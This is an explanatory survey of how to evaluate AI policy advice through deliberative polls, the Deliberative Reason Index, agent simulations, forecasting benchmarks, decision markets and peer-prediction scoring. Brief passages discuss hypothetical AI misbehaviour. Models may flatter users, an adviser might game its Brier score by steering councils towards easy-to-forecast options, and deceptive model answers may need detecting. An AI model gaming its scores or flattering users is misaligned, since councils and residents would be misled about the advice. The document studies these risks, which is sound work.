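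Vague wording makes agreement easy, at least for simulated people. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 discussions in which AI agents drafted a policy on behalf of invented characters. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. Real disagreement appeared only after the researchers switched the task to dividing a budget among four priorities, where more money for one meant less for another. An evaluator who asks residents to rate advice on the bus route should likewise show them a reply that gives a specific height and states its drawbacks.

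In the Habermas Machine's defence, real people supplied the opinions and could reject the statements. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, cite the Habermas Machine as evidence that language models can help identify areas of agreement. They want people to keep reflecting and deciding for themselves, which is compatible with Flechtner's objection. The disagreement is mostly about how much a statement's popularity proves.

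### Comparing shifts in opinion

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) use deliberative polls as a reference standard for influence. They compare how people's opinions change when they talk to a language model with how opinions changed in a deliberative poll on the same question. They argue that people who disagree about a tax may still agree that a deliberative poll is a legitimate way to change someone's mind. Kaushal and Singh (2025) used the same name for an unrelated benchmark that tests language models deliberating with one another.

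The reference data came from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, each with 393 to 962 participants. Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from them, such as paying every adult $1,000 a month or building a new generation of nuclear plants. Half of the 12 topics concerned how AI chatbots should behave.

The experiment included 4,088 people in the United States, who each rated the proposals in one topic on a scale from 0 to 10. Each person then talked with one of six models, chosen at random: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. About three quarters discussed their topic, for ten minutes on average, and the rest, a control group, discussed travel. Everyone then rated the proposals again.

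Average opinion on the proposals tended to move in the same direction as it had in the polls. The p-value, the probability of seeing an association at least this strong if there were none, was 0.02 for the political questions and 0.01 for the chatbot questions. These values are good evidence of an association, but they don't measure how closely the movements matched. The control group showed no sign of an association, with p-values of 0.46 and 0.26. The six models had similar effects on opinion, although participants rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most aspects of the conversation.

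The standard deviation of opinions, a measure of their spread, fell by 0.13 in the polls and rose by about 0.1 after conversations with the models. That rise wasn't significantly larger than in the control group (p = 0.07), so discussing the topic may not have caused it. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls and barely changed after the conversations. Comparing only average opinions would miss any such difference in how far apart people were, just as an expert panel's average rating can hide a split.

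Hewitt and colleagues stress that the same shift can have different causes. A homeowner might come to support six-storey buildings in a deliberative poll because a tenant described how rising rents forced her sister to leave, or in a chat because the model never mentioned the loss of light. The researchers suggest that sycophancy could explain the lack of convergence, since a model that agrees with each user would leave them as far apart as before, but they didn't test this. The models and the polls' briefing materials may also draw on the same expert opinion, which would produce similar shifts even in users who did very little thinking themselves.

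The researchers acknowledge other limits to the standard. Somebody has to choose what goes into a poll's briefing materials, so no poll is free of bias. All the data are American. Polls also go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. A model could even score badly for telling users an important fact that the poll had missed, if their opinions then moved the other way. Hewitt and colleagues therefore don't want developers to train models to match the polls.

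A council could use such a test to check whether talking to its adviser changes residents' views roughly as informed discussion would. The council would learn much less about the recommendation for the bus route, because nobody has held a deliberative poll about that street.

### The Deliberative Reason Index

Shifts in opinion don't show whether people reasoned well. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) try to measure this in *How Deliberation Happens* with the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI). They assume that people who have thought an issue through together may still disagree about what to do, but will agree about what the disagreement depends on, which theorists call meta-consensus. In such a group, the more similar two people's views about rents and daylight are, the more similarly they should rank the options.

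Members fill in a survey before and after the discussion. They rate 20 to 40 statements about the issue, which researchers call considerations, and rank a handful of policy options, their preferences. The researchers then make three calculations:

1. For every pair of members, they find the rank correlation between the two people's considerations, and separately between their preferences.
2. They take the gap between the two correlations, ignoring whether it is positive or negative.
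3. They average the gaps over all pairs, double the result and subtract it from 1.

As a formula:

DRI = 1 − (2/n) × Σ |ρ(Cᵢ, Cⱼ) − ρ(Pᵢ, Pⱼ)|

Here Cᵢ stands for person i's considerations, Pᵢ for their preferences and ρ for the Spearman rank correlation, and the sum covers all n pairs. Flechtner uses this version of the formula. The software package *deliberr* (Umbelino and Veri, 2026) offers both an original and an adjusted version, so anyone comparing scores should check that the researchers used the same one.

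In a small example, a tenant, a shopkeeper and a homeowner each rank four statements from 4 (agree most) to 1 (agree least). They also rank the three options for the bus route.

| | Tenant | Shopkeeper | Homeowner |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rents are too high." | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| "The shops need more customers." | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| "Building work would disrupt the street." | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| "Homes should keep their daylight." | 1 | 1 | 4 |
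| Options, best first | A, B, C | B, C, A | C, B, A |

When there are no ties, the Spearman correlation for k items is 1 − 6Σd²/(k(k² − 1)), where d is the difference between the two people's ranks for an item. This is 1 − Σd²/10 for the four statements and 1 − Σd²/4 for the three options. The tenant's and the shopkeeper's ranks for the statements differ by 2, 1, 1 and 0, so the squares add up to 6 and the correlation is 0.4. Their ranks for options A, B and C differ by 2, 1 and 1, so the squares again add up to 6, but the correlation is −0.5.

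| Pair | Considerations | Preferences | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant and shopkeeper | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.9 |
| Tenant and homeowner | −0.8 | −1 | 0.2 |
| Shopkeeper and homeowner | −0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

The average gap is 0.8, so the DRI is 1 − 1.6, or −0.6. The tenant and the homeowner disagree about almost everything, but they are consistent because their concerns differ about as much as their rankings of the options. Most of the inconsistency involves the shopkeeper, who shares more of the tenant's concerns but ranks the options more like the homeowner.

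During the discussion, the tenant points out that the people in 300 new homes would need somewhere to shop. The shopkeeper, who cares most about customers, still prefers option B but now puts A ahead of C. The three gaps shrink to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the DRI rises to 0.6, even though nobody has changed their first choice.

The DRI would also have risen to 0.6 if the shopkeeper had kept her old ranking and changed her reasons. If she now agreed most with the statement about building work, then the ones about daylight, rents and customers, in that order, the gaps would again be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The score would be the same whether she had learnt something about the building work or found better excuses for a choice she had already made.

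Agreement without shared reasons lowers the index. If the tenant and the homeowner copied the shopkeeper's new ranking without changing their considerations, the DRI would fall to −1.8. Flechtner gives the index a range of −1 to 1, but the formula allows lower scores. Two people who agreed on every consideration and ranked the options in exactly opposite orders would score −3.

Niemeyer and colleagues calculated the DRI for 19 real forums, and it rose in 16 of them. Group building, in which members worked out their own rules for the discussion at the start, helped most. At one forum, a citizens' jury on a road through Australia's Daintree rainforest, the DRI rose from −0.07 to 0.49. Before the discussion, members agreed about the considerations much more than their preferences suggested. Niemeyer and colleagues blame this mismatch on misleading claims by both environmental and development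 interests. In a separate study in Uppsala, Sweden, a control group that took the survey twice without deliberating didn't improve, so practice with the survey probably doesn't explain the gains.

The analysis covers the 387 of 722 participants who completed the surveys, and they may have been more engaged than the rest. The score also depends on which statements the survey contains. If it left out the empty premises along the road, two residents who disagreed about them might rank the options differently, and their survey answers would not show why. In the 2025 thesis, Flechtner proposes having a language model draw statements from a large collection of news articles. This would be cheaper than interviewing people, but it could miss concerns that newspapers rarely cover.

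To judge an AI adviser by this method, the council could assign residents at random to groups that use the adviser and groups that don't, then compare the change in DRI. A larger rise with the adviser would suggest that it helped people connect their choices to their reasons. The council should also check whether everyone had simply adopted the adviser's account of the problem, because that could raise the DRI too.

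### Groups of AI agents

*The Deliberative Deficit*, which Flechtner published in August 2026, applies the DRI to language models that talk to one another. The data come from 1,980 runs in Flechtner's earlier benchmark study, *Procedural Parity, Outcome Mismatch* (2026). In each run, five AI agents twice took the survey for one of 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies, such as climate policy or health care. In a third of the runs, the agents had no discussion between the two surveys. In another third, they received only an instruction to deliberate for two rounds. In the rest, they received fuller instructions to give reasons, engage with others' arguments and avoid agreeing too early.

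The 11 model configurations included GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking. Some of these models ran both with and without extended reasoning, and two configurations were groups that mixed models from different companies. With five repeats of every combination, there were 11 × 12 × 3 × 5 = 1,980 runs.

| Measure | Humans | AI groups |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the discussion (0–4) | 2.98 | 2.94 |
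| Gain in DRI | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Diversity before discussion | 18.78 | 6.51 |
| Diversity after discussion | 17.57 | 6.77 |

An automated scorer rated qualities such as respect and justification, and the AI groups did about as well as speakers at a Europe-wide deliberative poll. With the fuller instructions, their gain in DRI was about 30% of the human gain. Both gains are uncertain, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals of −0.004 to 0.076 for the AI groups and 0.026 to 0.196 for the humans. The AI groups gained most on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and their DRI fell on more contested questions such as Swiss health reform and begging in Uppsala. Flechtner treats these differences between topics as only suggestive.

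Flechtner measured diversity as the average distance between two members' survey answers, after putting all the questions on a common scale. The AI groups started with about a third of the diversity of the human assemblies. This matters when interpreting the DRI, because five agents with identical answers would score a perfect 1 without having reconciled anything.

Discussion brought the human members closer together by 1.21 on this scale. The AI agents moved slightly apart, by 0.26 with the fuller instructions and 0.37 with the basic ones. Flechtner thinks people converge because they combine different views into a shared understanding. The agents had few differences to combine, and they mostly elaborated on different parts of a position they already shared. Even after moving apart, they finished far closer together than the humans did.

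The contrast is less striking than it looks, because agents that start with nearly the same answers have little room to converge, and small random changes will tend to spread them out. Comparing them with the agents that took the survey twice without a discussion would show how much of the increase came from the discussion. Convergence is also an odd test of success here, since the DRI's inventors created it because they rejected agreement as the goal.

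Some of the similarity comes from the design. In most groups, five copies of the same model received the same instructions and ran at a setting that makes a model choose its most likely reply each time. Mixing models from different companies raised the starting diversity to about 9.5, still half the human level.

Flechtner then gave the agents different viewpoints in a pilot of 60 discussions on three topics. The researchers sorted real participants' views into five clusters per topic and wrote a persona for each cluster. This raised the starting diversity to 27.7, well above the human figure, perhaps because the personas emphasised each cluster's most distinctive views. On one topic the clusters contained 1, 2, 2, 10 and 14 people, but one agent represented each cluster, so one participant's opinions counted as much as those of 14 others.

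The DRI didn't improve. The agents' agreement on considerations rose by 0.066, close to the 0.077 in the human assemblies on the same topics. Their agreement on preferences didn't rise, while the humans' rose by 0.104. The agents seem to have conceded one another's points but kept the rankings they had started with, perhaps because their instructions told them to adopt their viewpoint consistently. Flechtner concludes instead that they adjusted their considerations to match their preferences, but that should have raised the DRI, as it did when the shopkeeper changed her reasons.

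The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. *The Deliberative Deficit* also covers only off-the-shelf systems, not ones trained to deliberate. *Can LLMs deliberate?* introduces DelibSim, a simulation environment that researchers can use to run this kind of test on other models.

### Can simulated residents replace real ones?

If AI agents could stand in for residents, a council could consult a mini-public for the price of some computing time. Flechtner's results are a good reason not to rely on agents with invented or averaged opinions. Kreia Umbelino and Veri, whose work Flechtner reviews, compared 54 language models with 526 people who had taken part in a deliberation. The models' answers fitted the participants' pattern of reasoning less well than the participants' own answers did, with an average DRI of 0.18 against 0.34. The models hadn't heard the discussions,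 though, so part of the difference may come from what people learnt there.

Agents that speak for particular people are a more promising substitute. In November 2026 Anthis and colleagues reported an experiment in which 746 Americans helped to divide budgets for AI safety. Each person tried three processes:

- They joined a discussion with four AI agents.
- An AI agent interviewed them and then spoke for them in a discussion with other agents.
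- A single model interviewed them and wrote the policy without any discussion.

Anthis and colleagues report that having an agent closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between using the single model and taking part directly. That figure matches the results of their satisfaction questionnaire. On their ten-point satisfaction scale, having an agent closed only a little over half of the gap, with averages of 6.1 for the single model, 6.9 for having an agent and 7.6 for taking part directly.

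Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, but one felt that theirs had been "steamrolled". Taking part directly changed people's own budgets by 15.4 percentage points on average, compared with 13.9 when an agent spoke for them. The gap is small, but people who aren't in the discussion have less chance to hear something that changes their mind, and mini-publics are held largely to give people that chance. The experiment didn't include a discussion among humans, so neither process can be compared with one. Participants were evenly split between preferring an agent and preferring to talk to other people.

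Using agents also creates a new kind of inequality. In 5,947 further discussions between agents representing simulated people, agents had more influence on the final budget if they were instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative, if they spoke later, or if they were based on Claude Opus 5. A homeowner who told her agent to be stubborn could therefore get more of what she wanted than a tenant who felt just as strongly but told his to be reasonable.

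Some supporters of citizens' assemblies object to simulating public deliberation at all. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) ask how technology can strengthen people's ability to deliberate. DemocracyNext, the institute that published the paper, says AI weakens self-reflection when agents represent participants in simulated discussions. It prefers tools that prompt people to set out their own values and notice the tensions between them.

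Simulated residents can still help a council prepare for a real mini-public. Responses from an agent playing a shopkeeper might reveal that the briefing never mentions building work, and organisers could fix that before anyone arrives. Real shopkeepers could then correct the agent's mistakes, which they could not do if the agents' conclusions were used as the reference standard.

### Cost, framing and pressure to agree

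Real mini-publics are expensive. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland point out that deliberative polls need trained facilitators, careful sampling, a venue and payments to participants, so even well-funded ones rarely involve more than a few hundred people. They argue that AI could cut the cost by translating, summarising contributions and moderating discussions, but acknowledge that language models' summaries often underrepresent minority views. An evaluator can also spread the cost by testing many AI systems against the same mini-public. The council could ask residents once how they weigh rents, daylight and trade, then use the answers for several streets, as long as it allowed for each street's own complications.

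Organisers can influence the result by choosing the question, experts and briefing materials. Niemeyer and colleagues found no sign that experts' framing had driven the gains in DRI, and they argue that hearing from advocates on several sides weakens its effect. They also see nothing wrong with members adopting an expert's view after reflecting on it. That is a reasonable answer about the experts, but it doesn't address how organisers choose the question. A council that asks residents how tall buildings should be has already set aside a tenant's view that the real problem is rent. It would help to let tenants, shopkeepers and homeowners review the question and briefing beforehand, and to let members add their own options.

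High agreement is harder to interpret. Kyi and colleagues cite a study of mini-publics in which 75% of proposed policies had the support of more than 90% of members. Members may have persuaded one another, dropped proposals that would have failed, or felt they had to go along with the rest. In 2004, members of an assembly on electoral reform in British Columbia came under pressure towards the end to join a consensus, because a united recommendation would carry more weight in the coming referendum. Niemeyer and colleagues found that expecting to affect policy directly could worsen a group's reasoning on complex issues if the group had done little group building.

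They give two reasons to doubt that conformity explains the rise in DRI. Members fill in the surveys privately, so they gain nothing by pretending to agree. Pairs who went on disagreeing also became more consistent, which pressure to agree wouldn't explain. As in the Delphi method, someone may still give way because she is outnumbered, but the private surveys give the evaluator a useful check. If 90% of members vote for option A in the room and only 60% rank it first in private, the private figure is the better reference standard.

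### People the lottery misses

Choosing members by age and income corrects for some of the differences between people who accept an invitation and people who don't, but some people never receive an invitation. An assembly on homelessness that recruits by post will miss most homeless people. Kyi and colleagues suggest paying members, covering travel and childcare, and offering online sessions with live translation. These measures help people who want to attend but can't, and do less for those who don't trust the council.

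Mirroring the population also leaves small groups with very few seats. If wheelchair users make up 2% of the town, they get one seat in 50, and one person can't speak for all of them on whether the new pavements will be wide enough. Organisers can reserve extra seats for the people whom a decision affects most, but the seats then no longer mirror the town. Kyi and colleagues suggest that some groups may need to deliberate separately, so that the majority doesn't drown out their concerns. An evaluator could then compare the advice with both sets of conclusions and report where they differ.

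Even a well-chosen group depends on the information in its briefing. If the briefing includes a forecast of 300 new homes under option A and developers build only 100, the members may have reasoned carefully together and still chosen an option they would have rejected with a better forecast.

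## Checking the forecasts inside the advice

If a piece of advice includes a prediction that developers will complete 300 homes under option A, tenants and homeowners can both check it by waiting and counting the homes. An evaluator can therefore score the predictions in a piece of advice even when nobody agrees about the recommendation.

### Turning sentences into forecasts

Suppose the adviser writes that option A "should bring plenty of new homes fairly soon, without much harm to the shops". No outcome could prove this wrong, because "plenty", "fairly soon" and "much harm" have no fixed meaning. A scorable forecast needs an event, a date, a probability and a source that will settle whether the event happened. If the adviser gave no probability, the evaluator has to ask for one before the council votes and keep a dated record of the reply.

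Ten years is also a long time to wait for a verdict on an adviser the council is using now, so the evaluator can ask about earlier steps on the way to 300 homes. Suppose the council adopts option A at the start of 2027:

| Forecast | Source | Probability | What happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers apply to build at least 100 homes by the end of 2028 | Planning register | 90% | They did | 0.01 |
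| At least three shops on the route close by the end of 2029 | Business tax records | 20% | Fewer closed | 0.04 |
| Developers complete at least 100 homes by the end of 2030 | Building inspectors' records | 70% | They didn't | 0.49 |

The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The 70% forecast that failed scores (0.7 − 0)², or 0.49. If developers had completed the homes, it would have scored (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. The three forecasts average 0.18, while an adviser that answered 50% every time would score 0.25.

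The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a forecaster does best by reporting what they believe. If the adviser's honest estimate is 70%, reporting it gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Claiming certainty would give 0.30 and hedging at 50% would give 0.25, which are both worse because lower scores are better. Counting right and wrong calls doesn't encourage honesty in this way, because a forecast of 51% gets the same credit as one of 99%. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that betting profits depend partly on the size and timing of the bets and on the bettor's appetite for risk.

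An average Brier score can hide poor forecasts of the events a council cares about most. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine 50 questions about events with an even chance of happening and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the others averages 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events beyond their 5% chance, but cuts the score on the others from 0.25 to 0.15, averages about 0.10 and so looks better. A council might care most about a rare event, such as a developer going bankrupt and leaving a block half built, so the evaluator should report forecasts of such events separately.

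Calibration, another common measure, has a similar weakness. A forecaster is well calibrated if events they rate at 70% happen about 70% of the time. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a forecaster who gives each of 100 cardinals in a conclave a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated but no help. Giving 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, is less well calibrated but much more useful. An adviser could likewise give every shop on the bus route the town's average risk of closing without identifying the ones in trouble.

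Forecasts about one street also tend to succeed or fail together. If interest rates rise, developers may delay everything, and 30 forecasts will fail for the same reason. This rewards gambling, because an adviser that bases every forecast on rates staying low will score very well or very badly, while one that allows for both possibilities will score somewhere in the middle. When an evaluator compares 20 advisers over one period, the winner may just have made the luckiest assumption. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods.

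### Backtesting on past decisions

Evaluators who can't wait for results often use backtesting. They choose a past decision, give the model only what people knew at the time and compare its forecasts with what happened. For the bus route, an evaluator might find 50 streets where a council raised the height limit in 2022, give the model that year's planning documents and ask it how many homes developers would complete by 2025.

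The main flaw is that the model may have seen the outcome in training. One local news story about empty flats could be enough for it to recall the answer instead of forecasting it. Evaluators try to prevent this by using events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its developer says the training data end, but these dates are unreliable. A version of GPT-4o from August 2024 gave its cutoff as October 2023 and reported no record of Joe Biden meeting Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of their meeting that month. They acknowledge that it may have guessed, because the press had discussed a visit in October. Using events after the model's release date is safer.

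That limit rules out backtesting for much of the advice on the bus route. To backtest a ten-year forecast, an evaluator would need a model that had learnt nothing from the past ten years, and today's AI advisers are all far too recent. Evaluators can cleanly backtest only their short-term forecasts.

Letting the model search the web creates another leak, even if the evaluator restricts the search to old pages. Site owners edit pages without changing the date, and search engines rank old pages using newer data. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages dated before December 2018 and found prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only during the pandemic.

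A model can sometimes infer the answer from the question itself. Suppose someone in 2025 tests a model on a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the evaluator can already know the answer only if it is "no". For reasons like this, at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting dataset and at least 10% in another needed no real forecasting. Questions written from old news stories are also biased, because newspapers report what happened more often than what didn't. In one such dataset, even weak classifiers got more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right.

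Paleka and colleagues show that these flaws could have inflated results, but they don't prove that any particular result was inflated. *AI forecasting in 2026* raises similar doubts about papers in which language models beat the best human forecasters in backtests, since many of those papers report problems with leakage.

### ForecastBench and the best human forecasters

ForecastBench avoids most leakage by asking about events that haven't happened yet. Software generates its dataset questions from data on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts, while its market questions come from websites where people bet on or forecast public events. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the benchmark and compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction.

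AI systems have caught up quickly with superforecasters. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters. By July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above superforecasters on market questions.

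"Indistinguishable" can mean that two forecasters are equally good or that there are too few results to tell them apart. The p-value for the difference from the superforecasters was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for those from xAI and Google DeepMind. The human forecasts date from 2024. The superforecasters and the latest models answered no questions in common, so the institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty.

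Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. Good Judgment sells superforecasting services, but the objection is reasonable. The institute acknowledges that its comparison grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives more recent results for human forecasters, from the forecasting platform Metaculus. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system, but on short-term public questions the best AI systems are now about as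 good as the best people.

It matters to a council how AI models arrive at their forecasts. ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent market price for each market question, and Good Judgment notes that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with the market price and found that 442 did significantly worse, while none did clearly better once the analysis allowed for the number of tests. The paper describes this as the price the forecasters saw, but its calculation uses the price on the forecast due date, which was ten days newer and more accurate. When compared with an estimate of how the older price would have performed, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries still did no better than copying that price.

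There is no prediction market on the corridor council's bus route, so its adviser would have no price to start from. The institute tested its own baseline models both with and without market prices. Dominus puts their typical score at 68.1 with prices and 51.5 without, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 50. These models lacked the tools that the leading systems use, so the drop may be smaller for a good adviser, but the council should still ask for results on questions without a market price.

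Benchmark questions also cover different topics from planning advice. When Paleka and colleagues examined ForecastBench in 2025, 3,353 of its 6,402 questions concerned security and defence, nearly all generated from one database of conflicts. A system could do well on those and still be poor at predicting whether developers will abandon a site. The best evidence would be its record on small-town planning questions. Councils could build that record together by logging every forecast their advisers make.

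### The options the council rejects

Suppose the adviser forecasts that rents in ten years will be 5% lower under option A than under option C. The council chooses A, and rents rise by 10%. The council can't find out whether rents under C would have risen by 16%, which would make the adviser about right, or stayed the same, which would mean it got the direction wrong.

Evaluators can sometimes estimate what would have happened without a policy change. For *No Note Is an Island* (2026), researchers studied policy changes at Weibo Annotations, a crowdsourced fact-checking system on the Chinese social network Weibo. They fitted a statistical model to the activity before each change, projected it forward as if the change had never happened and compared the projection with the real figures. They labelled an outcome "stable" if the two were within 20% of each other. Language models and 12 people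 familiar with the system then forecast whether each of 40 outcomes would rise, fall or stay stable.

The answer key in that test is an estimate. If a scandal brought many more users to Weibo in the same fortnight, the estimate would wrongly include the extra activity in the policy's effect. The researchers also set the 20% threshold after seeing how it would divide the answers, and all 40 questions came from only five policies. A projection of rents on one street over ten years would be much less certain, since it would lack the daily figures that a website produces.

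Researchers can also ask a model directly what would have happened without a policy. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) gives models a policy, a country and a year, and asks whether an outcome would have gone up, gone down or stayed much the same without the policy. Some of its prompts first require the model to list the causes at work and any alternative explanations. An evaluator could use that format for the bus route and check the listed causes against studies of other towns.

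### Conditional forecasts

A council can ask for a conditional forecast for each option: what rents will be if it chooses A, and what they will be if it chooses C. The evaluator later scores the forecast for the option the council chose and discards the other. Even if both forecasts are accurate, they can mislead the council about the effects of the options. Dynomight's *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* explains that the chance of an outcome after you learn that an event happened isn't the same as its chance if you make the event happen.

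Suppose the housing market is equally likely to be busy or quiet, and option A makes rents 5% lower than option C would in both cases. Developers lobby hard in a busy market, so the council is likely to choose A then.

| Market | Chance that the council chooses A | Rent under A | Rent under C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 80% | £1,140 | £1,200 |
| Quiet | 20% | £855 | £900 |

If you know only that the council chose A, the market is probably busy, and the expected rent is £1,083 (0.8 × £1,140 + 0.2 × £855). If it chose C, the expected rent is £960. Both forecasts are correct, but a councillor who compared them would conclude that six-storey buildings raise rents by £123.

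Asking separately about busy and quiet markets would solve the problem here. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) suggests doing this with many variables at once, which would exhaust a human forecaster but would be easy for an AI system. This works only if the variables include whatever influenced both the council and the rents. In tests by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Alexander expected gradual improvement and thought the systems still trailed the best superforecasters.

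The institute is also testing forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same saved position with one decision changed. This lets them see the results of every option, which a council can't do. The test could reveal whether a system confuses what a decision causes with what tends to accompany it, though success in a game wouldn't prove that the system understands housing.

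### Markets that choose the policy

The economist Robin Hanson proposed using conditional forecasts to make decisions. In a decision market, people are rewarded for improving the forecast for each option, and the decision-maker picks the option with the best forecast. Bets on the rejected options are void, which gives forecasters a reason to lie. Chen, Kash and colleagues show this in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* with an example about hiring a software developer.

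The same numbers can be applied to the bus route. Suppose the council wants average rents to stay below £1,000, and the market's forecast for the chance of that is 60% under option A and 80% under option B. One forecaster believes the true figures are 70% and 80%. If she reports them honestly, the council chooses B, and she earns nothing because the forecast for B already matched hers. If she instead reports 70% for A but less than 70% for B, the council chooses A, which she believes is the worse option, and she can expect a reward for improving A's forecast.

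Chen and colleagues prove that a scoring method can always make honesty the single best strategy only if every option has some chance of being chosen. If the council will never pick C, nobody will score the forecast for C, so a forecaster loses nothing by making it up.

In their solution, the council chooses partly by lottery and divides each reward by the chance that the chosen option had of being picked. Suppose the leading option has a 90% chance of being picked and two other options have 5% each. A forecaster who has earned £100 for improving the forecast for one of the 5% options receives £2,000 if the council picks it and nothing if it doesn't. Her expected reward is £100 however likely the council is to pick that option, so she has no reason to manipulate the choice.

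The council can favour the leading option as heavily as it likes. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that forecasters only need to trust that every option remains possible. But at odds of one in 1,000 the £100 reward becomes £100,000, and the possible loss grows without limit as the odds shrink. Hanson points out in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that forecasts conditional on random decisions also solve the problem of cause and effect. The result of a lottery doesn't depend on whether the housing market is busy, so learning the result reveals nothing about the market.

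Choosing at random means the council must sometimes carry out a policy it expects to be worse. That might be acceptable for the wording of a reminder letter, but few homeowners would accept a six-storey block chosen by lottery. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring forecasts of something observable that stands in for the result. For example, before voting, the council could invite developers to submit outline bids for all three heights and score the forecasts of how many would bid. It could then choose a height without a lottery, but bids are an imperfect stand-in because a developer who bids may never build.

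An AI adviser could have bad incentives even without a market. Suppose its maker trains it to improve its Brier score, which counts only the forecasts for options that councils choose. Forecasting what happens under the two-storey limit is easy, because very little gets built. The adviser could therefore improve its score by steering councils towards leaving things as they are.

### Questions that never resolve

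Some evaluators score forecasters against one another, so they don't need an outcome. Karger and colleagues proposed one such method, reciprocal scoring, in 2021. Two groups of skilled forecasters answer the same question separately, and each forecaster is scored on how close they come to the other group's median. Suppose the question is how much lower rents would have been under A than under C. If the other group's median is 6%, a forecaster who said 5% has a squared error of 1, and one who said 2% has a squared error of 16.

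The idea is that the best way to predict what careful strangers will conclude is to work out the right answer. Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers later became known, and found that it produced forecasts about as accurate as those made under ordinary scoring. They also used it to estimate how many deaths different COVID-19 policies would prevent. But if both groups relied on the same flawed rent study, they would agree closely and score well, and a lone forecaster who noticed the flaw would score best by not mentioning it.

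The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, gives a well-informed minority a better chance of scoring well. Each person answers the question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted.

Suppose 100 planners say whether rents would have been lower under option A and predict what share of the group will say yes. Forty say yes, but the typical prediction was 25%. (Prelec uses a geometric mean.) Those who said yes each receive the natural logarithm of 0.40/0.25, or 0.47. Those who said no each receive the natural logarithm of 0.60/0.75, or −0.22, even though they are the majority. Another part of the score rewards planners for predicting the split accurately.

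This works because people tend to treat their own view as evidence of what others think. People who believe that A would have lowered rents will expect more yes answers than people who don't, so the honest answer is likely to be more common than the group predicts. In theory, honesty is then each person's best strategy, as long as the others are honest, the group is large and everyone began with the same assumptions. The method doesn't protect against a shared error. If 80 planners said yes because of the flawed study, and the group had predicted 70%, the wrong answer would earn a positive score.

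Peer prediction is a broader family of methods that reward an answer for how well it helps to predict other people's answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied it to language models and found that it could resist deceptive answers even when the models doing the scoring were much smaller than those they scored. Ordinary LLM judges did badly under those conditions. Peer prediction is therefore useful for catching deception, but honest mistakes are harder to catch because models learn from much of the same text. If they have all wrongly learned that raising height limits quickly leads to new homes, each model's answer will help to predict the others', and the method will reward the mistake.

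Some markets are designed to settle in a similar way, without waiting for an outcome. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that they reward truthful trading only if the traders start from a common prior, meaning the same beliefs before anyone receives private information. An economist who trusts markets and a tenant who has been evicted twice may not start from the same beliefs. An evaluator can partly guard against this by mixing in questions that will resolve within a year, without telling the forecasters which ones. If the group agrees on those and turns out to be wrong, its agreement about rents under option C deserves less trust.

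### Testing advice across many futures

A council can ask how badly each option might turn out instead of looking for the most accurate forecast. In *Human-Simulation Interaction*, Huanxing Chen (2026) argues that policy simulations work better for exploring than for predicting. To explore, a planner repeatedly changes the assumptions to find out when a strategy succeeds or fails. Chen criticises simulations built from language models because users tend to pose a scenario, read the reply and judge whether it sounds right, without comparing many scenarios. Chen does not test these claims experimentally, and acknowledges that exploration can also create false confidence.

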